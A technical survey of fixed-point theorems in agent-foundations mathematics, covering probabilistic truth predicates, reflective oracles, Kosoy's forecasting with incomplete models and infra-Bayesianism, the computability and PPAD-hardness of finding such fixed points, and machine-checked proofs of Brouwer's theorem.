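Logical inductors assign prices to sentences about their own prices. In 2013, three years before *Logical Induction*, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász used Kakutani's theorem to prove that a probability assignment can describe itself almost exactly. Their draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, the four spent a week proving that successive versions of Christiano's idea could not work before they found one that might. Vanessa Kosoy applied Kakutani's theorem to forecasting in 2017.

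### A probability assignment that describes itself

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no sufficiently expressive language can contain a predicate True such that, for every sentence φ in the language, True('φ') holds exactly when φ does. The obstacle is the liar sentence, which is equivalent to the claim that it is not true. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) gives two standard responses. One is to define truth for each language only in a richer language. The other is to leave some sentences neither true nor false, but then many non-paradoxical sentences also lose their truth values.

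The 2013 draft replaces truth with probability. It starts with a theory T, such as the usual axioms of set theory, and adds a symbol Pr to its language. The aim is to find a function P that assigns a probability to every sentence of the enlarged language, including sentences about Pr, so that what P implies about Pr is true of P itself. P must also be coherent, which means we can weight the models of the language (the structures that make each sentence true or false) so that P(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true.

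Ideally, P(φ) would lie strictly between two rational numbers a and b exactly when P gives probability 1 to the sentence "a < Pr('φ') < b". No coherent P can satisfy this condition. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "Pr('G') < 1". If P(G) is below 1, then by the condition P gives probability 1 to "Pr('G') < 1", and therefore to G, so P(G) = 1. If P(G) is 1, then P also gives probability 1 to "Pr('G') < 1", so by the condition P(G) is below 1.

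Christiano and his co-authors keep only one direction. For every sentence φ and all rational a and b, their reflection principle is

$$a<P(\varphi)<b\;\Rightarrow\;P\bigl(a<\mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)<b\bigr)=1$$

where the corners mark the code of a sentence. Now P(G) = 1 causes no contradiction.

Yudkowsky's example is the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The principle would make the sentence certain if P gave it less than 0.3 and would give it probability zero if P gave it more, so its probability is exactly 0.3. P gives probability 1 to the claim that Pr lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001 for this sentence, but only 0.3 to the claim that Pr is below 0.3, and 0.7 to the claim that it is not. A reflective oracle splits its answers about the machine N, with its threshold of 0.3, in the same proportions.

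### The proof that such an assignment exists

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* outlines the argument. The space A consists of all coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every sentence of T. It is a closed, convex subset of the product of one interval [0,1] per sentence, so it is compact. The set-valued map f sends P to the set of all Q in A that describe P correctly:

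$$f(P)=\{Q\in A : Q(a<\mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)<b)=1 \text{ whenever } a<P(\varphi)<b\}$$

A fixed point is an assignment that describes itself correctly, which is what the reflection principle requires.

The set f(P) is nonempty because we can take any model of T and interpret the symbol Pr as the function P. The assignment that gives 1 to every sentence true in this model and 0 to every other sentence then belongs to f(P). For this to work, T must have no axioms about Pr, since such an axiom might be false for some P in A. In the discussion of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a commenter pointed out that set theory's rule for forming sets therefore cannot use conditions that mention Pr. The set f(P) is convex because if several assignments give a sentence probability 1, so does any average of them.

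The graph of f is closed because the inequalities are strict. Suppose Pₙ converges to P, Qₙ converges to Q, and each Qₙ is in f(Pₙ). If a < P(φ) < b, then a < Pₙ(φ) < b for all large n. Those Qₙ give probability 1 to "a < Pr('φ') < b", and so does Q. With ≤ in place of <, the graph would not be closed. If Pₙ(φ) = 0.3 + 1/n, then Qₙ gives probability 0 to "Pr('φ') ≤ 0.3", and so does Q. But P(φ) = 0.3, so the rule would require Q to give that sentence probability 1. With strict inequalities, the rule does not constrain the probability of "a < Pr('φ') < b" when P(φ) equals a or b, just as a reflective oracle's answer is unconstrained when a machine's output probability equals the threshold.

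### What the weaker principle gives up

P can approximate its own probabilities within any margin of error, but can't always state them exactly. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses the sentence G from above to show that the error is literally infinitesimal. Since P(G) = 1, the reflection principle gives probability 1 to "Pr('G') > 1 − ε" for each positive rational ε. There are only countably many of these sentences, so with probability 1 they are all true together. G, which states that Pr('G') is below 1, also has probability 1. So P gives probability 1 to Pr('G') being below 1 but above 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, which is impossible for a real number. P therefore gives probability zero to the theories in which the numbers are the standard ones and Pr describes an ordinary real-valued function, although P is such a function. The post traces this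 to countable additivity, and constructs a finitely additive measure on the standard theories that satisfies a version of the principle.

*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that no coherent P that satisfies the reflection principle gives positive probability to the claim that Pr is coherent and satisfies the same kind of principle. The argument is easiest to follow when P gives that claim probability 1. In any model where the 30 percent sentence is true, Pr gives the sentence a probability below 0.3. If Pr obeys the principle there, it gives probability 1 to the statement that this probability is below 0.3. But that statement is the 30 percent sentence itself, so its probability under Pr would be 1, not below 0.3. The sentence is therefore true in no model that has any weight, and P would give it probability 0 instead of 0.3.

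The result ended a plan to raise P's confidence in its own reliability by repeatedly conditioning on that reliability. Requiring only that P's expectation of Pr('φ') equal P(φ) may avoid the problem, because overestimates and underestimates can then cancel. Another application of Kakutani's theorem appears to give an assignment that satisfies this principle and assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does.

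Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* develops a theory of self-referential probability without Kakutani's theorem, by adapting a construction that Saul Kripke devised for truth. Kripke starts with no settled sentences and adds those that the earlier stages settle, never withdrawing one, until he reaches a fixed point, where a further stage adds nothing. This fixed point comes from an ordering, not from compactness or convexity. The drawback of Campbell-Moore's theory is that some sentences get only a range of probabilities, which may be the whole interval from 0 to 1.

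### Forecasting when every hypothesis is incomplete

Reflective oracles widen Solomonoff's class of hypotheses to include the true source of the data, even when that source includes other agents. Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) leaves the true source outside the class and lets each hypothesis describe only part of the world.

An incomplete model is a convex set M of probability measures on infinite sequences of observations. It is true if the actual measure μ belongs to M, and several incomplete models can be true at once. One example is the rule Kusum studied, that every second bit repeats the one before it. Another is that each of a noisy sensor's three readings has probability at least 0.1 at every step. This model covers any process observed through a sensor that replaces the real state with a uniformly random reading 30 percent of the time.

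Kosoy proves that for any countable collection of incomplete models, there is a single forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability one, to every true model in the collection. The actual measure may depend on the forecasts, so an adversary can choose it. The predictions converge in the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, or earth mover's distance, which Kosoy rescales at each step so that it continues to measure predictions about the future. This convergence is weaker than what a Bayesian gets when the truth is among the hypotheses.

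The forecaster is a market like the one in logical induction. Each incomplete model has gamblers who profit if the model is true and the forecast contradicts it. If the forecast gives one of the sensor's readings a probability of 4 percent, a gambler can buy a ticket for 4 cents that pays $1 on that reading. The ticket is worth at least 10 cents under every measure in the model. In general, the bet comes from the Hahn–Banach theorem, which separates a closed convex set from a point outside it. Here it gives a payoff whose expected value is higher under every measure in the model than under the forecast. A market that prevents unlimited profits therefore forces its forecasts towards every true model.

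### Where Kosoy uses the fixed-point theorem

Let X be the compact space of possible observation sequences. A bet β gives an amount β(μ, x) for each forecast μ and each sequence x, and it must be continuous in both. The gambler pays the expected amount under the forecast, so the net gain is

$$\beta(\mu,x)-\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mu}[\beta(\mu,x')]$$

The first lemma in Kosoy's appendix on markets states that some forecast μ makes this gain at most zero for every x. The proof uses the Kakutani–Fan theorem, which Kosoy calls the Kakutani–Glicksberg–Fan theorem.

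The space is the set of all probability measures on X, where measures converge if the expected value of every continuous function does. It is compact and convex. The map K sends μ to the set of all measures that put their whole probability on the sequences where β(μ, x) is largest. K(μ) is nonempty because a continuous function on a compact space has a maximum, and convex because averages of such measures also put their whole probability on those sequences. K has a closed graph because ν belongs to K(μ) exactly if the expected value of β(μ, x) under ν equals the maximum, and both quantities vary continuously. At a fixed point, the gambler has paid the maximum for the bet, so no outcome can bring a profit.

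If a gambler buys 1 − 2p shares in a single event with probability p, K maps every p below 1/2 to 1, every p above 1/2 to 0, and 1/2 to the whole interval [0, 1]. This is the set-valued map from Matching Pennies. For the same gambler, the map in logical induction sends p to 1 − p. Both maps have the fixed point 1/2, but the second is continuous and so needs only Brouwer's theorem. The set-valued map is therefore optional, at least when there are finitely many outcomes, although it makes the proof for infinitely many very short.

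Kosoy then budgets and combines the gamblers as in logical induction, and the combined gambler's losses can't exceed π⁴/36, or about 2.7. Because the observations are random, the proof also requires the theory of martingales (fair games). The Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski selection theorem ensures that the chosen forecast depends measurably on past observations. Kosoy does not consider computing time.

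The four constructions use these spaces and maps:

| Construction | Compact convex space | Map | Meaning of a fixed point | Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective oracle | Tables of probabilities for all queries and machines | Sends a candidate to all candidates that follow from it by the one-step rules | The oracle's answers match the machines' behaviour | Kakutani–Fan |
| Logical inductor, for one day | Price lists for finitely many sentences | Adds the trader's orders to the prices and cuts off at 0 and 1 | The trader cannot profit in any world | Brouwer |
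| Probabilistic truth predicate | Coherent assignments that give T probability 1 | Sends P to all assignments that describe P correctly | P describes itself correctly, up to an infinitesimal error | Kakutani–Fan |
| Incomplete models, for one forecast | Probability measures on observation sequences | Sends μ to all measures concentrated where the bet pays most | The gambler cannot profit on any sequence | Kakutani–Fan |

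### From incomplete models to infra-Bayesianism

An agent whose forecast converges to a set of measures still needs a rule for choosing actions. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, supplies one. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* describes the theory's starting point as Kosoy's scattered posts about incomplete models. The agent's belief is a closed convex set of distributions, which decision theorists call a credal set, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst-case expected reward. In an example from *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), an agent bets on the colour of a ball. If it knows only that the probability of red is between 30 and 60 percent, a bet that pays $100 on red is worth $30.

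In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Kosoy argued that an agent can't have a perfect model of itself, because trying to build one leads to an infinite loop. Reflective oracles break that loop by answering the agent's questions about itself. An agent with an incomplete model can instead leave those questions open.

Later infra-Bayesian work shows that the market does not always need a fixed-point theorem. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies an agent that repeatedly picks an action and sees an outcome. Each hypothesis gives a convex set of outcome distributions for every action. The paper's market has one bettor per hypothesis, plus a pessimistic bettor who profits when the odds overstate the reward. Without the pessimistic bettor, the market could keep predicting a reward of 0.9 from an action that always gives 0.8, since both numbers are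 consistent with a true hypothesis that the reward is at least 0.7.

Appel and Kosoy set the odds by minimising a convex function, built mainly from the squared distances between the odds and each bettor's hypothesis. At the minimum, the bets balance, so the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. For example, if two bettors with $1 each give an event probabilities of 20 and 80 percent, and the pessimist is ignored, the function is lowest at even odds. If the event happens, the bettor who gave it 80 percent ends up with about $1.32 and the other with about $0.68. If it doesn't, these amounts are reversed.

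This works because Appel and Kosoy design the bettors so that all the bets come from the slopes of one convex function. The 2017 theorem has to cover any continuous gambler, and a minimum is not enough for that. For finitely many hypotheses and outcomes, the new method is computable and has explicit error bounds. With 1,000 hypotheses, there is a 99 percent probability that the expected squared distances between the odds and a true hypothesis add up to at most about 12.2 over any number of rounds. The full decision algorithm is still not efficient. The 2025 theory sets its odds without a fixed-point theorem, but an appendix uses Kakutani's theorem in a proof about policies for robust Markov decision processes, where the agent knows only a set of possible distributions for the next state.

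### Agents that act on proofs

The problem that motivated the 2013 truth predicate came from a different theory of agents, in which an agent replaces its own program only after proving that the new version is safe. Suppose the agent reasons in a formal theory T, and the new version will take an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe. To approve the new version, the agent must infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe", without knowing which actions will come up.

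Löb's theorem blocks this step. It states that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ. The agent can therefore make the inference only for actions whose safety it can already prove. It can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory, but that successor faces the same problem. As *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* explains, each generation would trust less mathematics than the one before.

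The proof of Löb's theorem uses a fixed point, a sentence ψ equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ", which comes from the diagonal lemma rather than Kakutani's theorem. Formalising the proof requires a formal account of provability, so adding Kakutani's theorem to a proof library would not help. Yudkowsky hoped that the probabilistic truth predicate would remove the obstacle, but wrote in the announcement that this would take a computable version of the theory and a worked example of an agent using it to modify itself. The later impossibility result weakens that hope, because an agent that assigns probability zero to its own reliability has little reason to trust a successor that reasons in the same way.

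## How far the fixed points can be computed

Yudkowsky wanted a computable version of the probabilistic truth predicate. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* partly achieves this. It constructs a probability distribution that satisfies the reflection principle for its own defining formula, and an algorithm can approximate the distribution with guesses that converge to it. The method, which the post describes as technical rather than fundamental, keeps the underlying theory from proving much about the distribution, so that statements about the distribution's own probabilities don't contradict the theory.

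Reflective oracles reach the same level. At least one is limit-computable, and none is computable.

### Why no reflective oracle is computable

Suppose an algorithm could compute, to any accuracy, the probability that some reflective oracle O answers 1 to a given query. We could then write a machine D that estimates this probability for the query (D, 1/2) to within 1/3. D outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise.

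D flips no coins and always halts, so its output is always the same. If the output is 1, O must answer 1 with certainty, so the estimate is at least 2/3 and D outputs 0, a contradiction. If the output is 0, O must answer 0 with certainty, so the estimate is at most 1/3 and D outputs 1, again a contradiction. The liar machine avoids this problem because its output depends on a random bit from the oracle, whereas D's output depends on an estimate of the probability behind that bit, which does not vary between runs.

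No algorithm can answer every query, even if the queries are limited to programs that never call the oracle. Take a program that outputs 1, outputs 0 or runs forever. At the threshold 1/2, the oracle must answer 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and may answer anything in the third. Scott Aaronson named this task the consistent guessing problem. *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* proves that no program decides halting correctly with every consistent guesser.

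The proof shows that a machine halts whichever guesser it consults exactly when a certain propositional theory proves a certain sentence. A halting oracle can determine whether the theory proves the sentence, because a program can search for a derivation. If every guesser could be made to decide halting, a halting oracle could therefore determine which machines with a halting oracle halt, which is impossible.

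### A search that converges to an oracle

To obtain a limit-computable oracle, Leike and colleagues search through finite approximations. They list all queries as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. A k-partial oracle is a table that gives each of the first k queries a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ between 0 and 1, as the probability of answering 1. There are (2ᵏ + 1)ᵏ such tables, which makes 3 for k = 1, 25 for k = 2, 729 for k = 3 and about 10³⁰ for k = 10. (The paper counts only two tables for k = 1, overlooking the value 1/2, but nothing depends on this.)

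The next step is to run machines for at most k steps each, with such a table in place of an oracle. If a machine makes a listed query whose entry is v, it receives 1 with probability v − 2⁻ᵏ and 0 with probability 1 − v − 2⁻ᵏ, where a negative number counts as zero. With the remaining probability, it stops without output. It also stops without output if it makes an unlisted query. These runs can only underestimate the probabilities that a machine would output 0 or 1 with a full oracle close to the table. They involve finitely many steps and coin flips, so a program can calculate the underestimates exactly.

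A table is partially reflective if it passes two checks for each of its k queries (M, p):

- If M outputs 1 with an underestimated probability above p, the entry is 1.
- If M outputs 0 with an underestimated probability above 1 − p, the entry is 0.

For the liar machine at threshold 1/2, if an entry is v, the probability of output 1 is underestimated as 1 − v − 2⁻ᵏ. This exceeds 1/2 when v is below 1/2 − 2⁻ᵏ, so the entry fails the check. Entries above 1/2 + 2⁻ᵏ fail in the same way. Once k is large enough for the machine to finish its run, only 1/2 and its two neighbours on the grid remain, and the neighbours approach 1/2 as k grows.

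A (k+1)-partial oracle extends a k-partial one if it changes none of the first k entries by more than 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. The algorithm starts with a table for one query and looks for a partially reflective extension, then for an extension of that, and so on. When it finds none, it backtracks and tries another table at the previous level. For example, an entry of 0 for a program that outputs 1 after a million steps can pass every check for a very long time and then fail, and the algorithm has to undo everything it built on that entry.

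Each level has finitely many tables, so the algorithm can change its choice at any level only finitely often. Each entry therefore converges. Nothing marks when an entry has settled, and no algorithm can compute a bound on when it will, because such a bound would make the oracle computable.

The limit O is reflective. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability above p when it runs with O. The underestimates rise towards this probability as k grows, so at some level they exceed p. From that level on, the entry for (M, p) must be 1, so O answers 1. The same argument applies to output 0.

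This step requires underestimates that never decrease, and the 2016 paper does not quite guarantee this. It subtracts 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ from the probability of each answer, which is too little. Suppose an entry is 1/2 at k = 3 and drops to 7/16 at k = 4, which an extension permits. Subtracting 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ then makes the probability of receiving a 1 fall from 0.4375 to about 0.406. Wyeth and colleagues subtract 2⁻ᵏ instead, which gives 0.375 both times.

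### What the search takes for granted

Leike and colleagues call their proof constructive, and Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), presents it as a new proof that reflective oracles exist. This is only partly right. The algorithm consults no oracle, and all its checks are finite, but the proof must also show that the search never runs out of tables at any level. That requires an infinite chain of partially reflective tables, each extending the one before.

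To get the chain, the 2016 paper takes a reflective oracle from the 2015 existence theorem and rounds its answers to finer and finer grids. The 2025 version does the same with its own existence theorem, so both proofs still depend on the Kakutani–Fan theorem. Logical induction similarly relies on Brouwer's theorem only to guarantee that its search for rational prices succeeds. That search halts with an answer it has verified, whereas the oracle search may have to revise its answers at any point.

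### Reflective oracles and the halting problem

A halting oracle can compute any limit-computable function to any accuracy, because it can decide whether the guesses ever move by more than a given amount after a given stage. But a machine with access to a limit-computable reflective oracle O cannot decide halting. Suppose such a machine H output 1 with probability above 1/2 for programs that halt and below 1/2 for programs that don't. Querying O about H at threshold 1/2 would then always give the right answer. A machine could use these answers to compute O's probabilities, which would lead to the same contradiction with D as before.

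Leike and colleagues conclude that no single machine decides halting with every reflective oracle, but some reflective oracles do decide halting. Wyeth and colleagues showed that we can freely choose the completion of a machine that never halts. If we choose 1 on input n when the nth program halts and 0 when it doesn't, we can determine with one query to the resulting oracle whether that program halts. Such an oracle cannot be limit-computable.

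A comment on the post about consistent guessing gives the sharper result that some reflective oracles are low. The halting problem for machines that consult a low oracle is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. The result follows from the low basis theorem, by which every infinite computable binary tree has a low infinite branch. The theorem applies because the tables of the search form a tree with finitely many branches at each point, which one can recode as a binary tree.

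Although a reflective oracle is fairly weak, it makes the optimal predictor computable and includes it in its own class of hypotheses, which no deterministic oracle can do. Kusum notes that for any deterministic oracle A, the optimal predictor for the hypotheses that A makes lower semicomputable is only limit-computable relative to A. A stronger oracle can compute that predictor, but it also enlarges the class of hypotheses, and the optimal predictor for the larger class is again only limit-computable relative to the stronger oracle.

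Fixed points can be hard to compute even without infinitely many queries. Brattka, Le Roux and colleagues (2012), in *Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem*, studied how hard it is to find the fixed points that Brouwer's theorem guarantees. In dimension two and above, the task is computably equivalent to Weak Kőnig's Lemma, which states that every infinite binary tree has an infinite branch. Some computable infinite binary trees have no computable infinite branch, so some computable maps of a square to itself have no computable fixed point. The task is no easier when the maps can stretch distances by at most 1 percent. Logical induction avoids this obstacle because it accepts prices at which a trader can still gain a little, and a program can compute such approximate fixed points.

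### From oracles to Nash equilibria and back

Fallenstein and colleagues connect reflective oracles to finite games in both directions. Suppose each of n players chooses 0 or 1, and utilities lie between 0 and 1. Let uᵢ(1) and uᵢ(0) be player i's expected utilities from the two actions, given how the others play. Let Eᵢ be the machine already used to compare two actions, which here outputs 1 with probability (uᵢ(1) − uᵢ(0) + 1)/2. If each player i asks the oracle about (Eᵢ, 1/2) and plays the answer, the players are in a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on these n queries.

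In Matching Pennies, let 1 stand for heads, and let s₁ and s₂ be the players' probabilities of heads. E₁ outputs 1 with probability s₂, and E₂ outputs 1 with probability 1 − s₁. A reflective oracle must make the first player choose heads if s₂ is above 1/2 and tails if it is below. It must make the second player choose tails if s₁ is above 1/2 and heads if it is below. Only s₁ = s₂ = 1/2 meets these conditions. Every equilibrium of every such game with rational payoffs arises from some oracle, because one can fix the equilibrium's probabilities as answers, and the existence theorem guarantees that the remaining answers can be chosen consistently.

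The converse theorem applies to a finite set of n queries that is closed, meaning that the machines in it call the oracle only on queries in the set, and bounded, meaning that no machine makes more than B calls. Fallenstein and colleagues use such a set to construct a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two strategies. Any Nash equilibrium of this game gives answers that are reflective on the whole set.

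For a small example of the game, let S be a machine that queries the oracle about (S, 1/2) twice, outputs 0 if both answers are 1, and otherwise outputs 1. If the oracle returns 1 with probability x, then S outputs 1 with probability 1 − x². By the liar argument, this probability must be 1/2, so x = 1/√2, or about 0.707.

The game has one main player, who plays 1 with probability x. Playing 0 gives the main player a payoff of 1/2, the threshold in the query. Playing 1 should give an expected payoff of 1 − x², so that the main player's best reply follows the threshold rule. To achieve this, the game has two copy players, who must play 1 with the same probability as the main player but independently. The main player's payoff for playing 1 is 0 if both copies play 1, and 1 otherwise. Two copies are needed because using one player's action for both independent answers would make both of them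 1 with probability x, not x².

An auxiliary player keeps each copy in line through a variant of Matching Pennies. The copy earns 1 by matching the auxiliary player's action. The auxiliary player earns 1 in two situations:

- It plays 0 while the copy plays 1 and the main player plays 0.
- It plays 1 while the copy plays 0 and the main player plays 1.

Let c be the copy's probability of playing 1. The auxiliary player's expected payoff is c(1 − x) from playing 0 and (1 − c)x from playing 1, a difference of c − x. If c were above x, the auxiliary player would play 0 and the copy would match it, so c would be 0, which is not above x. If c were below x, both would play 1, so c would be 1, which is not below x. Therefore c = x at equilibrium.

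The game for S has five players. A set of 100 queries with up to ten calls each needs 2,100 players. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria can therefore be used to find the oracle's answers on such a set, although the exact answers may be irrational, as S shows.

### Building the full oracle from finite games

The full oracle has to answer infinitely many queries, some of them about machines that never halt. Finite games and a compactness argument are enough to construct it, as the following argument shows. The argument is this reference's own, and the 2015 paper does not address the question.

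For each k, the construction cuts off every machine after k steps. A machine outputs 0 if it has not output a bit by then or if it makes a query beyond the first k. A call about another machine now refers to that machine's cut-off version. The first k queries then form a finite, closed and bounded set, with at most k calls per machine. The converse theorem turns this set into a game with k(2k + 1) players, which is 210 for k = 10. By Nash's theorem, the game has an equilibrium, which gives the probability xₖ(M, p) of answering 1 to each query. Let eₖ(M) be the resulting probability that the cut-off version of M outputs 1. The answers obey the threshold rule of the original existence proof, with eₖ and xₖ in place of eval and query.

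These numbers need not converge as k grows. For example, the machine that repeats the oracle's answer about itself allows the values 0, 1/2 and 1, and the equilibria may jump between them. But there are only countably many of these sequences, and all their values lie between 0 and 1, so by compactness they all converge along a common subsequence. Let x(M, p) and e(M) be the limits along it, and let O answer 1 on (M, p) with probability x(M, p).

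The threshold rule holds in the limit for the same reason that the map in the original existence proof has a closed graph. To connect e(M) with what M does when it runs with O, fix a number of steps t. The probability that M outputs 1 within t steps depends continuously on finitely many of the oracle's answers, so its value at stage k converges to its value under O. At late stages, M is cut off only after step t, so eₖ(M) is at least the stage-k probability that M outputs 1 within t steps. Likewise, 1 − eₖ(M) is at least the stage-k probability that M outputs 0 within t steps. Taking the limit along the subsequence and then letting t go to infinity gives e(M) the same bounds as eval(M) in the original proof. O is therefore a step reflective oracle, with e(M) as the threshold for M.

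The limit has to include the output probabilities as well as the answers. Consider again the machine that calls the oracle on a fixed pair until the answer is 1, and then outputs 1. Suppose the answer is 1 with probability 1/k at stage k, and the cut-off machine has time for k calls. It outputs 1 with probability 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, which tends to about 0.63. In the limit the answer is never 1 and the machine never halts, so 0.63 is a legitimate cutoff. But it can't be determined from the limiting answers to that one pair alone.

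The cut-off games also fill the gap in the search proof. Rounding the answers from stage k to the grids of size 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 2⁻ᵏ gives a chain of k tables, each extending the one before. All of these tables pass the finite checks, because the underestimates never exceed the output probabilities of the cut-off machines. So chains of every finite length exist, and since each level has finitely many tables, Kőnig's lemma gives an infinite chain. The proof that a limit-computable oracle exists therefore needs Nash's theorem, which follows from Brouwer's, but not the infinite-dimensional Kakutani–Fan theorem.

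### More than two output symbols

With three symbols a, b and c, the oracle needs a cutoff for each, and the cutoffs must sum to 1. Applying the binary argument to each symbol separately can violate this requirement. We would replace each machine with three machines that output 1 if the original outputs a, b or c respectively, and cut off each of them with the default output 0. A machine that never halts would then get the cutoffs 0, 0 and 0.

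The fix is to cut off the original machine first, with the symbol a as its default output, and then ask about individual symbols. Every cut-off machine outputs exactly one symbol, so its three probabilities sum to 1 at each stage and in the limit. A machine that never halts gets a cutoff of 1 for a and 0 for the other two symbols. The rest of the argument is unchanged. Each query still has a yes-or-no answer, so the players still need only two strategies each, but there are three times as many players. If the symbols have types, such as moves and observations, each type needs its own default.

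Wyeth and colleagues also had to adapt the search. For each machine and symbol, they require that the table's entries never rise as the threshold p rises, and that at most one entry lie strictly between 0 and 1. They also require that the largest listed thresholds with entry 1 add up to at most 1 over all symbols, and that the smallest listed thresholds with entry 0 add up to at least 1. If a table gave the entry 1 to a, b and c at threshold 1/2, the first sum would be at least 1.5, so the search would reject the table. In the limit, the two conditions on the sums force the cutoffs to sum to exactly 1.

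### The cost of finding an equilibrium

Each cut-off game is finite, so an algorithm can approximate its equilibria, but probably not quickly. The relevant complexity class is PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou defined in 1994. In its standard problem, every point in a network has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out. Given a point where a path starts, the task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. Such a point must exist, but a short program can describe a network with exponentially long paths, and nobody has found a method that is fast in general. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class and a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in the class.

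*Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games* (2022) recounts how finding a Nash equilibrium was shown to be PPAD-complete. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved it for three-player games with an exponentially small permitted error. In *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007), Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng extended the result to two players and to errors that shrink only polynomially with the size of the game. One step of their proof pads a game with extra strategies that hardly affect its equilibria, which makes the same error larger relative to the size of the game.

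Polymatrix games, in which each pair of players plays a separate two-player game and the payoffs add up, are closest to the oracle constructions. *The Complexity of Non-Monotone Markets* (2012) proves that with n players and two strategies each, finding an equilibrium with error 1/n is PPAD-complete. Aviad Rubinstein's *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) proves that finding one with some constant error is also hard, even if each player interacts with only three others. *Pure-Circuit* (2022), by Deligkas and colleagues, introduces techniques to prove hardness at much larger constant errors.

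These results carry over to reflective oracles because the machines Eᵢ turn any such game into n short queries. Finding reflective answers to those queries is therefore PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PPAD. Loosening the definition to let the oracle answer freely whenever a machine's output probability is within a small constant of the threshold does not help much, because the players would still choose only actions within a constant of the best, and Rubinstein's theorem covers that case.

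Setting prices in logical induction is hard for the same reason. In a two-strategy polymatrix game, let the price of sentence i be the probability that player i plays 1, and let a trader buy uᵢ(1) − uᵢ(0) shares of that sentence. For Matching Pennies, with prices s₁ and s₂, the trader buys 2s₂ − 1 shares of the first sentence and 1 − 2s₁ of the second. The trader's maximum gain in any world equals the sum, over all players, of what each could gain by deviating alone. Prices that limit this gain to at most ε are therefore an approximate equilibrium of the game, so a market maker facing arbitrary traders of this kind would have a PPAD-hard task each day. This does not settle whether prices are as hard to find for the particular combined trader in *Logical Induction*.

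Equilibria are easier to compute in some games. Edith Elkind, Leslie Ann Goldberg and Paul Goldberg found a polynomial-time algorithm for two-strategy games in which the players form a path or a cycle and each affects only its neighbours. In several kinds of tree-shaped games, equilibria can be approximated efficiently, but finding an exact equilibrium of a polymatrix game on a tree is PPAD-complete when every player has 20 strategies.

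*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* tries to make the whole oracle computable by covering only machines that run for a limited time. It puts one overall limit on the running time and length of all the queries that follow from the first, so only finitely many queries matter. Limiting each query separately to polynomial time does not work, because a machine can write down an exponentially larger time limit in its next query. By repeating this, it could find out what any halting program outputs.

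Such an oracle would still be powerful. To find out whether any of exponentially many guesses solves a problem, a machine can ask whether a program that guesses at random succeeds with probability above a threshold set below the probability of any single guess. The post also sketches how a chain of machines, each passing its intermediate state to the next, could carry out long computations in little memory. A commenter found that sketch unclear and the existence proof not yet rigorous, but expected the proof to work. The theorem on finite, closed and bounded sets of queries seems to supply the missing step, because the limits on time and length make the set finite and bounded, and a default answer for calls that exceed those limits would make it closed.

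## Which fixed-point theorems have machine-checked proofs

One way to settle the doubts about resource-limited oracles would be to formalize the existence proof in a proof assistant. The work would be much shorter if a library already contained a fixed-point theorem that the proof could cite. Several systems have such theorems, but some of the proofs are easier to build on than others.

The maintainers of a shared library such as Mathlib keep its proofs working as definitions change. A standalone project compiles with the library version its authors chose, but may stop compiling later. A benchmark answer only has to pass a check on submission.

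### Brouwer's theorem from HOL Light to Lean 4

The survey *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) credits John Harrison with the HOL Light proof of Brouwer's theorem. Robert Himmelmann translated Harrison's proof for Isabelle, where it is now part of the standard analysis library. The Isabelle file *Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem* carries Harrison's copyright for 1998 to 2008 and follows a combinatorial argument by Harold Kuhn. *Brouwer fixed-point theorem*, a problem page in the AI prover benchmark lean-eval, also mentions a proof in Coq (now called Rocq).

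The theorem has been harder to formalize in Lean. Brendan Seamas Murphy proved it in Lean 3, the previous version of the language, using homology, which assigns algebraic objects to shapes. If a continuous map f from a ball to itself had no fixed point, one could send each point x to the place where the ray from f(x) through x leaves the ball. This would give a continuous map from the ball to its surface that keeps every surface point in place, and one can prove with homology that no such map exists. Murphy's proof never entered Lean's main library. When Tan (2023) asked in *Brouwer's fixed point theorem* whether the library had a proof, the reply was a link to Murphy's project.

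A year later, a Lean user who wanted to do game theory tried to move the proof to Lean 4. In *Brouwer's theorem*, metakuntyyy (2024) reported that the code no longer compiled. Murphy explained that it was already out of date with the library when it was finished, and that it broke when updated. It also contained about ten thousand lines copied from another project, and it defined simplices differently from Mathlib, which had meanwhile rebuilt its homological algebra. Two experienced Lean developers, Johan Commelin and Joël Riou, recommended using the old code as a detailed blueprint and writing the proof again. Nobody had found a mistake in the old code, but reusing it would have taken about as much work as starting over.

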